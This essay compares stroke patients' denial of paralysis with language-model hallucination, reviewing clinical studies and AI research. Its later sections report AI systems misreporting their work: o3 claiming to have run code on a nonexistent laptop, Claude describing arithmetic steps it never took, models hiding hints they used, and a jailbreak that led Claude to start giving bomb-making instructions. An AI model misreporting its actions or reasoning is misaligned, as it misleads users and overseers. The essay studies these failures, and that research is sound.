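The relatives were looking back, which weakens this evidence. A daughter who has just heard her father deny that his arm is paralysed will easily remember that he never admitted to being ill. Even if her memory is accurate, his personality might affect only how he talks about his condition, not whether he is aware of it.

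Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms have revived the theory that denial is motivated, in a form that gives the brain damage a role. Turnbull and Solms suggested that the stroke damages a right-hemisphere system that regulates emotion, which leaves patients unable to tolerate very distressing facts. Every stroke patient would rather not be paralysed, but on this account the wish overrides the evidence only in patients with this damage.

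Some clinical observations fit the view that denial is motivated. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes psychotherapy patients who were normally unaware of their paralysis but briefly acknowledged it, and became depressed, when the conversation turned to loss, even loss with no apparent connection to their disability. Gainotti mentions a man who became aware of his paralysis during treatment and was so distressed that he tried to avoid further sessions.

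The man's distress is weak evidence, since anyone would be upset to learn that he was paralysed, whatever had kept him from knowing it. The psychotherapy cases are stronger evidence because talking about an unrelated loss gives a patient no new information about her arm. But they are observations from treatment, without a comparison group.

Denial might also have a motive other than fear. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* describes Ramachandran's version, in which denial exaggerates an ordinary defence that keeps a person's beliefs coherent and behaviour stable. On this account, the patient is protecting the continuity between her present and past selves, not necessarily an image of herself as healthy. This motive is hard to distinguish from a simple failure to update her beliefs, because both lead her to describe herself as she was before the stroke.

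### Three objections

One review cited in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* gives rates of anosognosia from 28% to 85% after right-hemisphere strokes and from 0% to 17% after left-hemisphere strokes. Excluding patients with language problems from interviews exaggerates this gap, but probably doesn't create all of it. If patients denied paralysis because it is unbearable, the side of the body should make little difference, since a paralysed right arm is at least as bad for a right-handed person as a paralysed left one. Weinstein himself later accepted, in work with Friedland, that motivation alone could not explain the asymmetry.

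The modern theory explains it by placing the damaged emotional system in the right hemisphere. A theory that doesn't involve motivation can also explain it. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, proposes that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left because language developed mainly on the left. Patients would then tend to be unaware of any deficit that right-sided damage causes, especially one that affects automatic functions.

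The second objection is that patients deny some deficits and accept others. This doesn't always count against a motive, since somebody who complains of backache and denies a paralysed arm has denied the worse news. A comparison with neglect is more awkward for the theory. Paralysis is presumably more frightening than a tendency to leave the petals off the left side of a drawn daisy, so patients should deny paralysis more often. In the studies that Gainotti collected, they denied it less often:

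| Study | Unaware of paralysis or weakness | Unaware of neglect or visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach and colleagues (1986) | 12 of 36 | 28 of 32 |
| Berti and colleagues (1996) | 9 of 34 | 8 of 17 (neglect in drawing) |
| Marcel and colleagues (2004) | 12 of 42 | 8 of 16 |

In a further study of 57 patients, ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and only two showed the reverse pattern.

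Neglect is also harder to notice than a paralysed arm, so patients may be unaware of it simply because they have little evidence of it. The numbers therefore don't rule out a motive for denying paralysis, but they show that people with right-hemisphere damage are often unaware of deficits they have no strong reason to deny. This makes a special motive less necessary to explain their denial of paralysis.

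The third objection comes from the cold-water treatment that briefly restored awareness in Holé's three patients. Cold water in the ear cools the fluid in the organ of balance and sets it moving, which stimulates the brain as turning the head would. This doesn't make paralysis easier to bear, so it is hard to see why it would make a patient admit her paralysis if she had denied it because she couldn't face it.

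A defender of the theory could reply that the stimulation temporarily revives the damaged emotional system. But Bottini and colleagues report that it can also restore feeling in a numb limb and the sense of owning a limb that the patient had attributed to somebody else. A patient who can feel her arm again has better evidence about it, even if her emotions haven't changed. Nobody has shown which of these effects brings back awareness of paralysis, so the treatment is stronger evidence against a purely psychological theory than against the modern one.

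*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* cites work in which acute stroke patients' denial, judged from their behaviour, was independent of whether they had anosognosia. Denial was associated with less fear at the time and more depression later, as one would expect if it were a defence. Other studies found that depression was equally common in patients with and without anosognosia. So denial after a stroke seems to be real and to protect people for a while, but it may not be why someone believes that a paralysed arm works.

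### What happens when patients feel worse

In 2014, Besharati and colleagues tested whether emotion affects awareness of paralysis. Their main experiment included 16 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, eight of them anosognosic. The patients completed sentences, a task unrelated to movement. In the easy half, they supplied the obvious last word, and the experimenter praised them with remarks such as "Excellent work". In the hard half, they had to supply a word unrelated to the sentence, as in Fotopoulou's earlier test, and the experimenter criticized them with remarks such as "You are doing poorly so far".

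Before and after each half, the patients answered seven questions about their paralysis, some of which required them to try to wave or tie a knot. The researchers scored the answers as in Feinberg's interview. After the criticism, the anosognosic patients' scores improved by about 2.6 points out of 7, compared with 0.8 for the aware patients. Scores did not improve after praise.

Before the criticism, one woman insisted that she had no weakness anywhere and had just clapped her hands. Afterward she said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak". She was no longer sure she could tie a knot, and when she tried, she recognized that she couldn't.

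The aware patients had little room to improve, so the difference between the groups is less informative than the difference between praise and criticism within the anosognosic group. The order of praise and criticism doesn't explain that difference, because two other anosognosic patients who were criticized first also improved after the criticism, by 5 and 3.5 points. But one to three days later, the patients were no more aware than before the experiment.

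The result has other possible explanations. The criticism always came with the hard task, so failing at the task might have mattered more than feeling bad. Criticism may also make patients more modest about everything. To check whether the effect was specific, Besharati and colleagues asked three additional patients about their neglect as well, and criticism did not particularly improve their awareness of it. But only one of the three had anosognosia for hemiplegia, which is too few to rule out general modesty. The experiment also had no neutral-feedback condition.

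The result refutes the simple theory that right-hemisphere damage leaves patients unable to feel negative emotions. Both groups felt worse after criticism than after praise. On a scale from 0 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), the average rating was 2.2 after criticism and 3.8 after praise.

It is much less clear what the result means for motivated denial. If denial protects a patient from painful facts, criticism might make her more defensive and therefore less aware. But Besharati and colleagues point out that a supporter of the theory could equally describe the improvement as a lifting of repression. Since the theory can explain both outcomes, neither would support it.

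In one mixed account of denial, damage to the insula and the basal ganglia weakens the signals that carry information about the state of a person's body and make errors feel important. The evidence of paralysis then arrives with low precision, so she keeps her old belief. Criticism from another person makes her feel bad about herself by another route, which may allow the belief to change. Vuilleumier had similarly proposed that damage to the basal ganglia reduces the emotional drive to respond to errors.

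The brain scans give this account some support. Patients improved less after criticism if their strokes had damaged the putamen, which is part of the basal ganglia, or the front of the insula. Because the study had so few patients, Besharati and colleagues call the anatomical evidence preliminary and their explanation speculative. In this account, emotion helps make evidence persuasive, so a patient can remain unaware of a deficit without wishing to.

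### From motive to incentive

For a language model, the counterpart of a motive is an incentive in training. If training rewards one kind of answer more than another, the model becomes more likely to give the rewarded kind. A patient's fear would act at the moment of denial, but the incentive acts earlier, while developers are adjusting the model's weights. When a user later asks a question, only the trained tendency remains, and the model can follow it without representing any reward.

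Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common ways of scoring models reward guessing. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should never leave a blank, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than zero however unsure she is.

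"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When an exam gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a random date is worth trying, because it has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

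Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. Anyone who ranks models by this score will prefer the second.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Developers compete on such benchmarks, so they have a reason to prefer training methods that produce guesses.

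The same rule often applies directly during training. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) note that the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

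Training on human preferences may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident and fluent answers, and the reward system learns this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. Both papers base these claims on earlier research. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, with raters penalizing unjustified confidence for only one copy, and then compare how confident the copies sound when they are wrong.

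Preference training has also reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, in work cited by Kalai and colleagues. It could therefore make a model more accurate overall but leave it too confident about its remaining errors.

### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is

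0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 3 points.

(The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3 points,

which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Average score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
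| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under this rule, the model that answered "I don't know" to 40 questions still scores 60. The model that guessed has 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so it scores 70 − 90 = −20.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold so that a model can adjust its answers to it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or higher, but it does not include this penalty in the instructions. The test therefore measures how readily the products decline to answer in ordinary use.

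### Whether changed scoring helps

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt seems to have very little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models from 2025 on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told each model how many points it would lose for a wrong answer, from 1 to 100, allowed it to say "I don't know", and asked it to maximize its expected score.

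The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even at the highest penalty, and their error rates hardly changed. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets zero.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models have an ingrained habit of answering, but a very overconfident model would behave the same way. If it puts its chance of being right at 99.5%, it follows the rule correctly by answering, even though its estimate is wrong. Better evidence for habit comes from cases the researchers mention in which models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and still answered.

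A tendency to answer when faced with a question need not extend to every decision about risk. In Barkan's contract experiment, which also seems to conflict with this result, several models became much more selective. They decided whether to attempt a task before starting it, and they knew about their earlier failures, which might have made it easier to decline.

Changing the reward in training has a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small Qwen models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. On difficult mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gave these results, with the approximate figures worked out from the others:

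| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and about one correct answer in a hundred. A penalty of 10 removed more errors, but the model gave up about three correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. That trade makes sense for a medical question but not for a quiz. A smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

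*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different version of the reward. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments show that incentives can change how often a model abstains, but not that the model could already detect its limits. After training with moderate penalties, Mohamadi's logic model abstained on 60–95% of hard puzzles and only 5–10% of easy ones. It might already have had a usable measure of its own uncertainty that the old reward discouraged it from expressing. Or it might have learned during the new training which kinds of puzzle it tends to fail, perhaps from how complicated they look.

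Saying "I don't know" is only one kind of honest self-report. A model that has learned to decline hard puzzles could still claim to have run a test it never ran. Discouraging that through rewards would require checking the model's claims against the log, as well as checking its answers.

### Ignorance, habit and deception

The same confident false statement can come from a model that lacks the relevant information, one with a trained habit of sounding sure, or one that misreports what it represents as true.

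*Ignorance* is easiest to see with arbitrary facts. No pattern connects a person's name with his birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict the next word should invent answers about such facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of its birthday answers. A model that gives a different date each time it is asked probably hasn't learned the right one.

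*Habit* requires the model to have some information about its uncertainty that its answer leaves out. Such information often exists. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Probes can also find signals related to error, though these signals may not affect the model's answer. Doubt in the model's written reasoning, followed by a confident answer, is better evidence.

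*Knowing misreport* requires that the model have an internal record of the truth and use it in deciding what to say, so that the falsehood serves some end, such as passing a check. Fukui's contract review is not enough to establish this. The private notes showed more recognition than the final report, but the relevant information may have been lost when the model combined the notes from its several copies.

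Clinicians similarly distinguish denial from unawareness. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* quotes a description of denial as an attempt to cope with a "partially recognized problem", whereas an unaware person does not recognize that there is anything to cope with. Babinski had already considered a third possibility, that his patients were pretending, and rejected it.

With a model, researchers can vary the situation and compare the results. Suppose a coding model reports that all tests passed when the log shows that one failed. The three explanations would lead one to expect roughly the following:

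| | Private notes | Next step in the work | Report when the user can also see the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No mention of the failure | Continues as if the code worked | Still false |
| Habit | May mention the failure or express doubt | May try to repair the code | Usually still false |
| Knowing misreport | Mention the failure, and perhaps a reason to hide it | Works around the failure | More often accurate |

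No single column is enough, because a model's notes may omit information that influenced its answer, and a model that works around a failed test may have forgotten the failure by the time it writes its report. A warning that somebody will read the log might also make an ignorant model's report more accurate by prompting it to reread the log. To separate that case from deception, a researcher could ask every model to reread the log and restate the result in its notes before writing the report. If the notes then correctly record the failure, but the model reports success only to users who cannot see the log, ignorance and a general habit of sounding sure become poor explanations.

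## Invented excuses and invented actions

An examiner asks two paralysed patients to touch her hand, then asks each whether he did. One says no and explains that his arm is tired, while the other says yes. The first man knows he did not touch her hand and is wrong only about the reason, whereas the second is wrong about what happened. Neurologists call both answers confabulation, but the two may have different causes.

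Language models make both kinds of false statement. They report running code that they never ran, and they give incorrect accounts of how they reached an answer.

### Reasons for an arm that won't move

According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, patients with anosognosia have blamed their trouble on a sprain or a fractured arm, or played it down as a "little problem" like a recent cold. Such reasons can sound convincing. StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a reference article for clinicians, notes that a subtle case can take a long conversation to uncover.

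Some of these excuses may involve no faulty reasoning beyond the false belief. If a woman is sure that her left arm isn't paralyzed, a sprain is a sensible guess when she can't lift it. We therefore can't learn much from her excuse alone about what is impaired, beyond her failure to revise that belief.

A claim to have moved is harder to explain this way, because the patient is reporting an event she could have checked by looking, rather than guessing at a cause.

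### Claims to have moved

Babinski asked a patient to move a paralysed arm, and the patient replied "Voilà, c'est fait" ("There, it's done"). In *Illusory limb movements in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2000), Feinberg and colleagues counted such claims among 11 patients with a recent right-hemisphere stroke and a weak left arm. Five of them (45%) clearly claimed movements that had not happened.

With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. Feinberg and colleagues also selected patients for weakness, not unawareness, so the rate among anosognosic patients alone could be higher. The day of testing probably matters too. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) describes 29 anosognosic patients assessed for movement claims, and in 68% the condition had resolved within a week.

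In Feinberg's sample, patients who claimed that their paralysed arm had just moved tended to have more severe anosognosia (p = 0.002). This association may be partly circular, since the claim is itself a sign of unawareness. It also seems to conflict with Moro and colleagues' finding that false feelings of movement hardly distinguished unaware patients from aware ones.

The conflict may come from counting different things. *Illusory hand movements in the absence of asomatognosia* describes patients who feel the affected hand move without intending or controlling it, sometimes in imitation of the healthy hand. The hand is still, and the illusion can occur without anosognosia. In *Dissociation of anosognosia and phantom movement during the Wada test*, Lu, Barrett and colleagues (2000) studied nine epilepsy patients while a drug had shut down the right hemisphere. They found that feeling the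 paralysed arm move and failing to recognize its weakness did not reliably occur together.

So a person can feel her arm move and still know that it hasn't.

### Where the false answer comes from

The simplest account of confabulation is gap filling. When a question calls for information that patients don't have, they give a plausible answer instead. In one version, which *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reviews, the left hemisphere fills the gaps. When a stroke partly disconnects it from the right hemisphere, it produces its own explanations for the losses it encounters.

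Gap filling fits the excuses fairly well. But a person with a gap can also say "I don't know", and many people with severe memory loss describe their poor memory accurately. Gap filling also doesn't explain why a patient says his hand has moved while it is lying still in front of him.

A second account is that the brain fails to check its first answer. A healthy woman trying to remember her breakfast may first think of toast, then realize that she had toast yesterday. Without that check, she would have said "toast". Vocat and Vuilleumier included such a check in their *ABC model* of anosognosia, named after appreciation, belief and check. Appreciation is the experience of how well a function is working, such as the feel of an arm as it moves. When this experience is uncertain, the person should check the available information and, if necessary, change the belief. A patient with little feeling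 in the arm and a damaged ability to check would go on believing that the arm works.

Poor checking explains why a patient fails to reject a wrong answer, but not where the answer came from. In a third account, taken from the monitoring theory, claims of movement arise because the patient mistakes a plan for an action. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou argue in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) that people's sense of having moved normally depends mainly on what the brain predicted, and much less on signals from the limb.

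This requires that unaware patients can plan movements of the paralysed arm, as the experiments with ovals and the false hand suggested. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a further test with a wooden handle painted half pink and half yellow. Patients saw pictures of the handle at various angles and said which colour their thumb would touch if they grasped it. They then grasped the real handle at the same angles. For the paralysed hand, the researchers worked out the correct grip from the healthy hand's grip, since the two hands are mirror images.

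Eight patients with anosognosia and ten who were aware of their paralysis took part. In both groups, predicted and actual grips agreed around 80% of the time, somewhat less often than in healthy people. The unaware patients could evidently imagine using the paralysed hand, but the aware patients could do so just as well without claiming that the hand had moved. A plan may provide the content of the false claim, but something else must stop a patient from recognizing it as only a plan.

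Muscle recordings give mixed evidence that unaware patients try to carry out these plans. Berti and colleagues asked one such patient to reach with her paralysed left arm and recorded muscle activity on the left side of her neck, as happens when a person prepares to reach. Gold and colleagues had earlier studied a patient who tensed neither side of his chest when he tried to squeeze with his weak hand, although people who intend to squeeze normally tense both. Berti and colleagues question whether he had anosognosia, because his hand was not completely paralysed.

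### Did I do it, or only imagine it?

*Reality monitoring* is the ability to tell what one has perceived or done from what one has imagined. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2009) tested whether patients who are unaware of their paralysis are bad at it in *Reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*.

Their first experiment tested memory of drawings and did not involve movement. Participants read a word, such as "pen", and then either saw a drawing of the object or looked at an empty circle and imagined a drawing in it. Later they saw a list of old and new words. For each word they recognized, they said whether they had seen the drawing or imagined it.

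The ten anosognosic patients did worse than both the 20 healthy people and the seven patients who knew about their paralysis. If each anosognosic patient is paired with each of the seven aware patients, the anosognosic patient did worse in about 64 of the 70 pairs, according to the statistics in *The role of reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a later summary by the same group.

In the second experiment, participants heard phrases such as "point to the door" and either carried out the action, imagined carrying it out, or watched the experimenter do it. Afterwards they had to say which had happened. Healthy people did best, followed by patients who were aware of their deficits, and then anosognosic patients.

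This is weak evidence that patients confuse imagined movements with real ones. Only three anosognosic patients took part, compared with six aware ones. If each anosognosic patient is paired with each aware one, the anosognosic patient did worse in about 17 of the 18 pairs, which gives p = 0.048. If one more pair had gone the other way, p would have risen to about 0.10. The aware patients also did worse than healthy people, and Jenkinson and colleagues accept that trouble monitoring movements may be a general result of damage to the motor system.

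A low overall score also doesn't show which mistakes the patients made. Mistaking an imagined action for a performed one would explain the claim "I touched your hand", but other mistakes, such as attributing one's own action to the experimenter, would not. Participants also answered from memory after a whole series of actions, while a patient at the bedside makes his claim within seconds of trying to move.

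The experiment with drawings is better evidence, and it favours the checking account. If unaware patients also lose track of which pictures they imagined, their problem isn't limited to comparing movements with plans. The two accounts work best together, with the plan to move giving the patient the impression that the arm has moved and poor checking failing to correct it. Neither account explains why somebody would blame a sprain, so explaining the excuses still requires something like gap filling, or ordinary reasoning from a false belief.

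### Code that never ran

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. The model had no tool for running code in Transluce's tests, but it defended the claim when users challenged it.

The laptop did not exist, so the model did more than misreport a test result. Its claim resembles that of the patient who says "there, it's done", except that the patient was asked to perform an action, whereas the model invented one to support an answer. The laptop is a plausible detail that is absent from the record, like the Texas licence plate that another model described without a photograph.

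Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a smaller case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily calculate, the model gave an answer and claimed to have done a calculation. The researchers found no sign of that calculation in the model's internal activity. Unlike in the laptop case, some calculation could have gone undetected, because their method captures only part of what a model computes, even on short prompts.

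Fabrications of this kind are one form of hallucination, the general term for made-up content in a model's output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to measure whether a model will admit to hallucinating when it isn't penalized for doing so. After its main answer, the model writes a *confession* stating whether it broke any rules or cut corners. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing admitted in it lowers the reward for the main answer.

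*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results on one test for a version of GPT-5 trained in this way:

| | Admitted a hallucination | Did not admit one |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | About 47% |

The model hallucinated in about 42% of cases and admitted it in 93% of those. That admission rate is far better than the o3 conversations would suggest. However, the test covers hallucinations in general, not just invented actions, and the 42% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use. About one in five of all the admissions was also false, so a user could not simply believe the model whenever it reported a fault.

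OpenAI says that confessions usually fail because of real confusion, such as when the model doesn't recognize its mistake. On this evidence, most missed confessions are closer to unawareness than to lying. But a correct confession doesn't prove that the model recognized the problem while writing the answer. The finished answer is already in the model's context when it confesses, and the model may detect the error only when it processes that text again.

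### The right answer and the wrong method

A model can also complete a task correctly but misdescribe how it did so. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced how it reached the answer. One process estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95.

They then asked the model how it had found the answer. It described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

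Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate them internally without such a guide. It therefore developed a method that its training text does not describe.

Other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating positions on it, much as you can add five hours to nine o'clock by turning the hour hand to two. This differs from the method Anthropic found in Claude, but neither method involves carrying the 1.

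The wrong explanation is a minor failing in itself. A native English speaker who says "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball" may make up a rule she has never used if asked why. The question "how did you get that?" can also be a request to justify the answer, and the school method does justify it. Still, the model wrote that it had added the ones and carried the 1, which is a claim about the steps it took. The result shows that a model's explanation can come from a different source than the process it is supposed to describe.

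Explanations that leave out what decided the answer are more worrying. In another study from 2025, Anthropic put hints in questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint amounted to information the model had obtained without authorization, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

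Reasoning that omitted the hints was, on average, substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving them out to save space. Invented steps can fill that length, as in the cosine problem. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find intermediate steps, then presented them as a derivation.

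This is the closest counterpart to the patient's excuse, since the model gives a respectable reason in place of the real one. Researchers can check the model's account by removing the hint or tracing the computation, but nobody can trace in such detail how a patient came to say "sprain".

### How a model comes to report a step it never took

The rewards for confident answers discussed earlier may encourage false reports, but they don't explain why a model would mention a laptop. The training text is a more likely source. It contains many posts by people who ran code on their computers and described the result. When someone asks a model how it got a number, a similar report is a plausible continuation, whether or not the model has a tool for running code.

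The model's expectation of success is partly like that of a patient who has reached for things successfully all their life, but it comes from other people's history rather than its own.

A model may also lack a record of its own work. Some systems delete the hidden reasoning after each reply, so if the user then asks how the model got its answer, the model still has the answer but not the reasoning. Transluce raised this as a possible cause of o3's invented accounts of its actions. The nearest counterpart in people is memory loss in which the patient fills the gaps with invented memories. The typical patient with hemiplegia is a poor comparison, because he has only just tried to move and can look at his arm.

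Missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because a model can invent an action in its first reply, before the system has deleted anything. Missing reasoning also doesn't force a model to make something up. OpenAI reports that confessions remain effective even when the model wrote the original answer without reasoning first. A model can therefore give a truthful account from the visible text alone, even if it can only say "nothing here shows that I ran any code".

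Challenging a model's false report may lead it to invent more details. If a model has written that it ran code on a laptop, a user may ask which laptop. Naming one fits the earlier claim better than admitting that it never ran the code. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect within a single sentence. They tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and the model began to give instructions for making one. It switched to refusing only after finishing the sentence, partly because internal features that promote grammar and self-consistency had kept it going. This evidence is only suggestive, because an argument over several messages may work differently.

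Patients behave very similarly here, since their excuses also tend to become more elaborate when challenged, but the causes may differ. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* interprets many of the excuses as attempts to make sense of limitations that patients do notice, which is more than a tendency to continue a conversation consistently.

The confusion of plans with actions could also have a counterpart in coding models. A model often writes "next I'll run the tests" and then does something else. If a later summary lists the tests as completed, the model has reported a planned action as one it performed.

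Jenkinson's second experiment could be adapted to look for this. A researcher would have a model run ten commands, plan ten more without running them, and receive the results of another ten that the user ran. She would then replace the full log with a short summary, as many coding systems do when a conversation grows too long, and ask the model whether it had run each command. If its false claims were mostly about commands it had only planned, it would be making the same mistake that patients make under the plan account. If it claimed the user's commands just as often, it would more likely have lost track of who did what. She should also repeat the questions with the full log in place, because if the model still claimed the planned commands, the summary could not be the reason.

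## Third-person questions and confrontation with one's own errors

A patient who says he can tie a knot with both hands may answer differently when asked whether somebody else in his condition could. In *Anosognosia for plegia* (2004), Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith asked stroke patients how well they could do various tasks, such as tying a knot, in their present state, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). They then asked how well the examiner would do the same tasks if he were in the patient's state.

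Some patients rated themselves high and the examiner low. Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, reports that between 15% and 50% of the unaware patients with right-hemisphere damage did this. Only 12 of Marcel's 42 right-hemisphere patients were unaware of their arm's paralysis, so if the percentages refer to those 12, they amount to two to six people.

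If the patient believed that his present state was normal, he should have given the examiner a ten too. The lower rating suggests that he had some information about his paralysis and could work out how it would affect tying a knot. He may answer the question about himself from a lifetime of tying knots. He has no such history for the examiner, so he would have to reason from his current condition. The words "present state" suggest that something is wrong, but they appear in both versions of the question, so they can't explain the difference.

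The finding may not be robust, however. *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* reports that Berti and colleagues had used similar questions in 1996 and found no difference between the answers.

### Judging another patient

Researchers have also asked unaware patients about people who really are paralysed. House and Hodges showed photographs of people with and without disabilities to the woman who insisted that she could walk upstairs. Besharati reports that she correctly picked out the disabled people. When asked who was most like her, she chose somebody in a wheelchair.

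Other patients also fail to recognise paralysis in someone else. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran seated a person with a paralysed side next to each of three unaware patients, and two of the three denied that person's disability as well as their own. In 2011 Moro and colleagues asked 11 unaware patients to rate their own ability to do things like dressing and driving, and then the ability of a paralysed patient of the same age and sex who sat in front of them. Seven overrated both themselves and the other patient, while four were unaware only of their own limits.

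Mistaken beliefs about oneself, or a need for protection from bad news, could explain the four patients. They explain the seven less easily, since another person's paralysis contradicts no old belief about oneself and is much easier to bear. These seven may have had trouble recognizing paralysis at all, or working out what it prevents a person from doing.

### What would the physiotherapist say?

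Besharati and colleagues asked a different kind of third-person question in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022). The question was still about the patient, but the patient answered it from another person's point of view. They tested 34 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, 17 who were unaware of their paralysis and 17 who were aware of it. The unaware patients showed more awareness when they answered from the other person's point of view than from their own.

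Besharati's doctoral thesis describes what is almost certainly the same experiment in more detail. Patients answered three general questions, such as whether they could move their left arm as normal, and rated their ability to do seven actions, including clapping, shuffling cards and climbing a ladder. They did this once from their own point of view and once as they thought their physiotherapist would answer. The answers added up to a score from 0 (fully aware) to 100 (completely unaware). The median scores were:

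| | Own view | Physiotherapist's view |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware patients | 59 | 46 |
| Aware patients | 8 | 5 |

The drop from 59 to 46 was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two groups. An unaware patient typically thought the physiotherapist would overrate him too.

The drop also may not reflect awareness. A patient can know that his physiotherapist thinks he is paralysed and still believe she is wrong. By the time of the test, staff had probably told most of these patients about their paralysis, so some may just have reported what they had heard. Marcel's question is better here because nobody had told the patients how well the examiner would tie a knot with one arm.

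General modesty could also explain the lower ratings. All ten questions concerned movements that the stroke had impaired, so we don't know whether patients would also have rated their healthy right hand lower from the physiotherapist's point of view. If they had, the question would have made them more pessimistic about everything rather than more aware of the paralysis. The aware patients' ratings hardly changed, but they were already close to zero and had little room to fall.

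The improvement is surprising because unaware patients are generally worse than aware ones at working out what other people think. Beccherle and colleagues describe tests with short stories in which unaware patients found this particularly difficult. That may be why imagining the physiotherapist's opinion helped so little. In a second experiment, patients watched a 40-second video of someone playing a paralysed patient and judged that person's abilities. The unaware patients tended to be less accurate than the aware ones, though not significantly so, and it made no difference whose point of view they took.

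Changing the circumstances of a question can change the answer, even when the question involves no one but the patient. Beccherle and colleagues mention that a patient who claims to be able to walk may say it would be very difficult when he is facing a flight of stairs. They also describe a deception by Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran, in which a doctor told a patient unaware of his paralysis that an injection would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes. The syringe contained only salt water, but afterwards the patient reported that the arm was not moving and "seemed to want to do nothing". The same trick did not work on his healthy right arm, so he wasn't just agreeing with whatever the doctor told him.

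The injection gave him a harmless, temporary reason for his motionless arm. Supporters of the motivated-denial theory would say that this made the truth bearable. A failure to update his belief that the arm was normally healthy would explain his answer just as well, because the injection didn't conflict with that belief.

### Watching oneself on video

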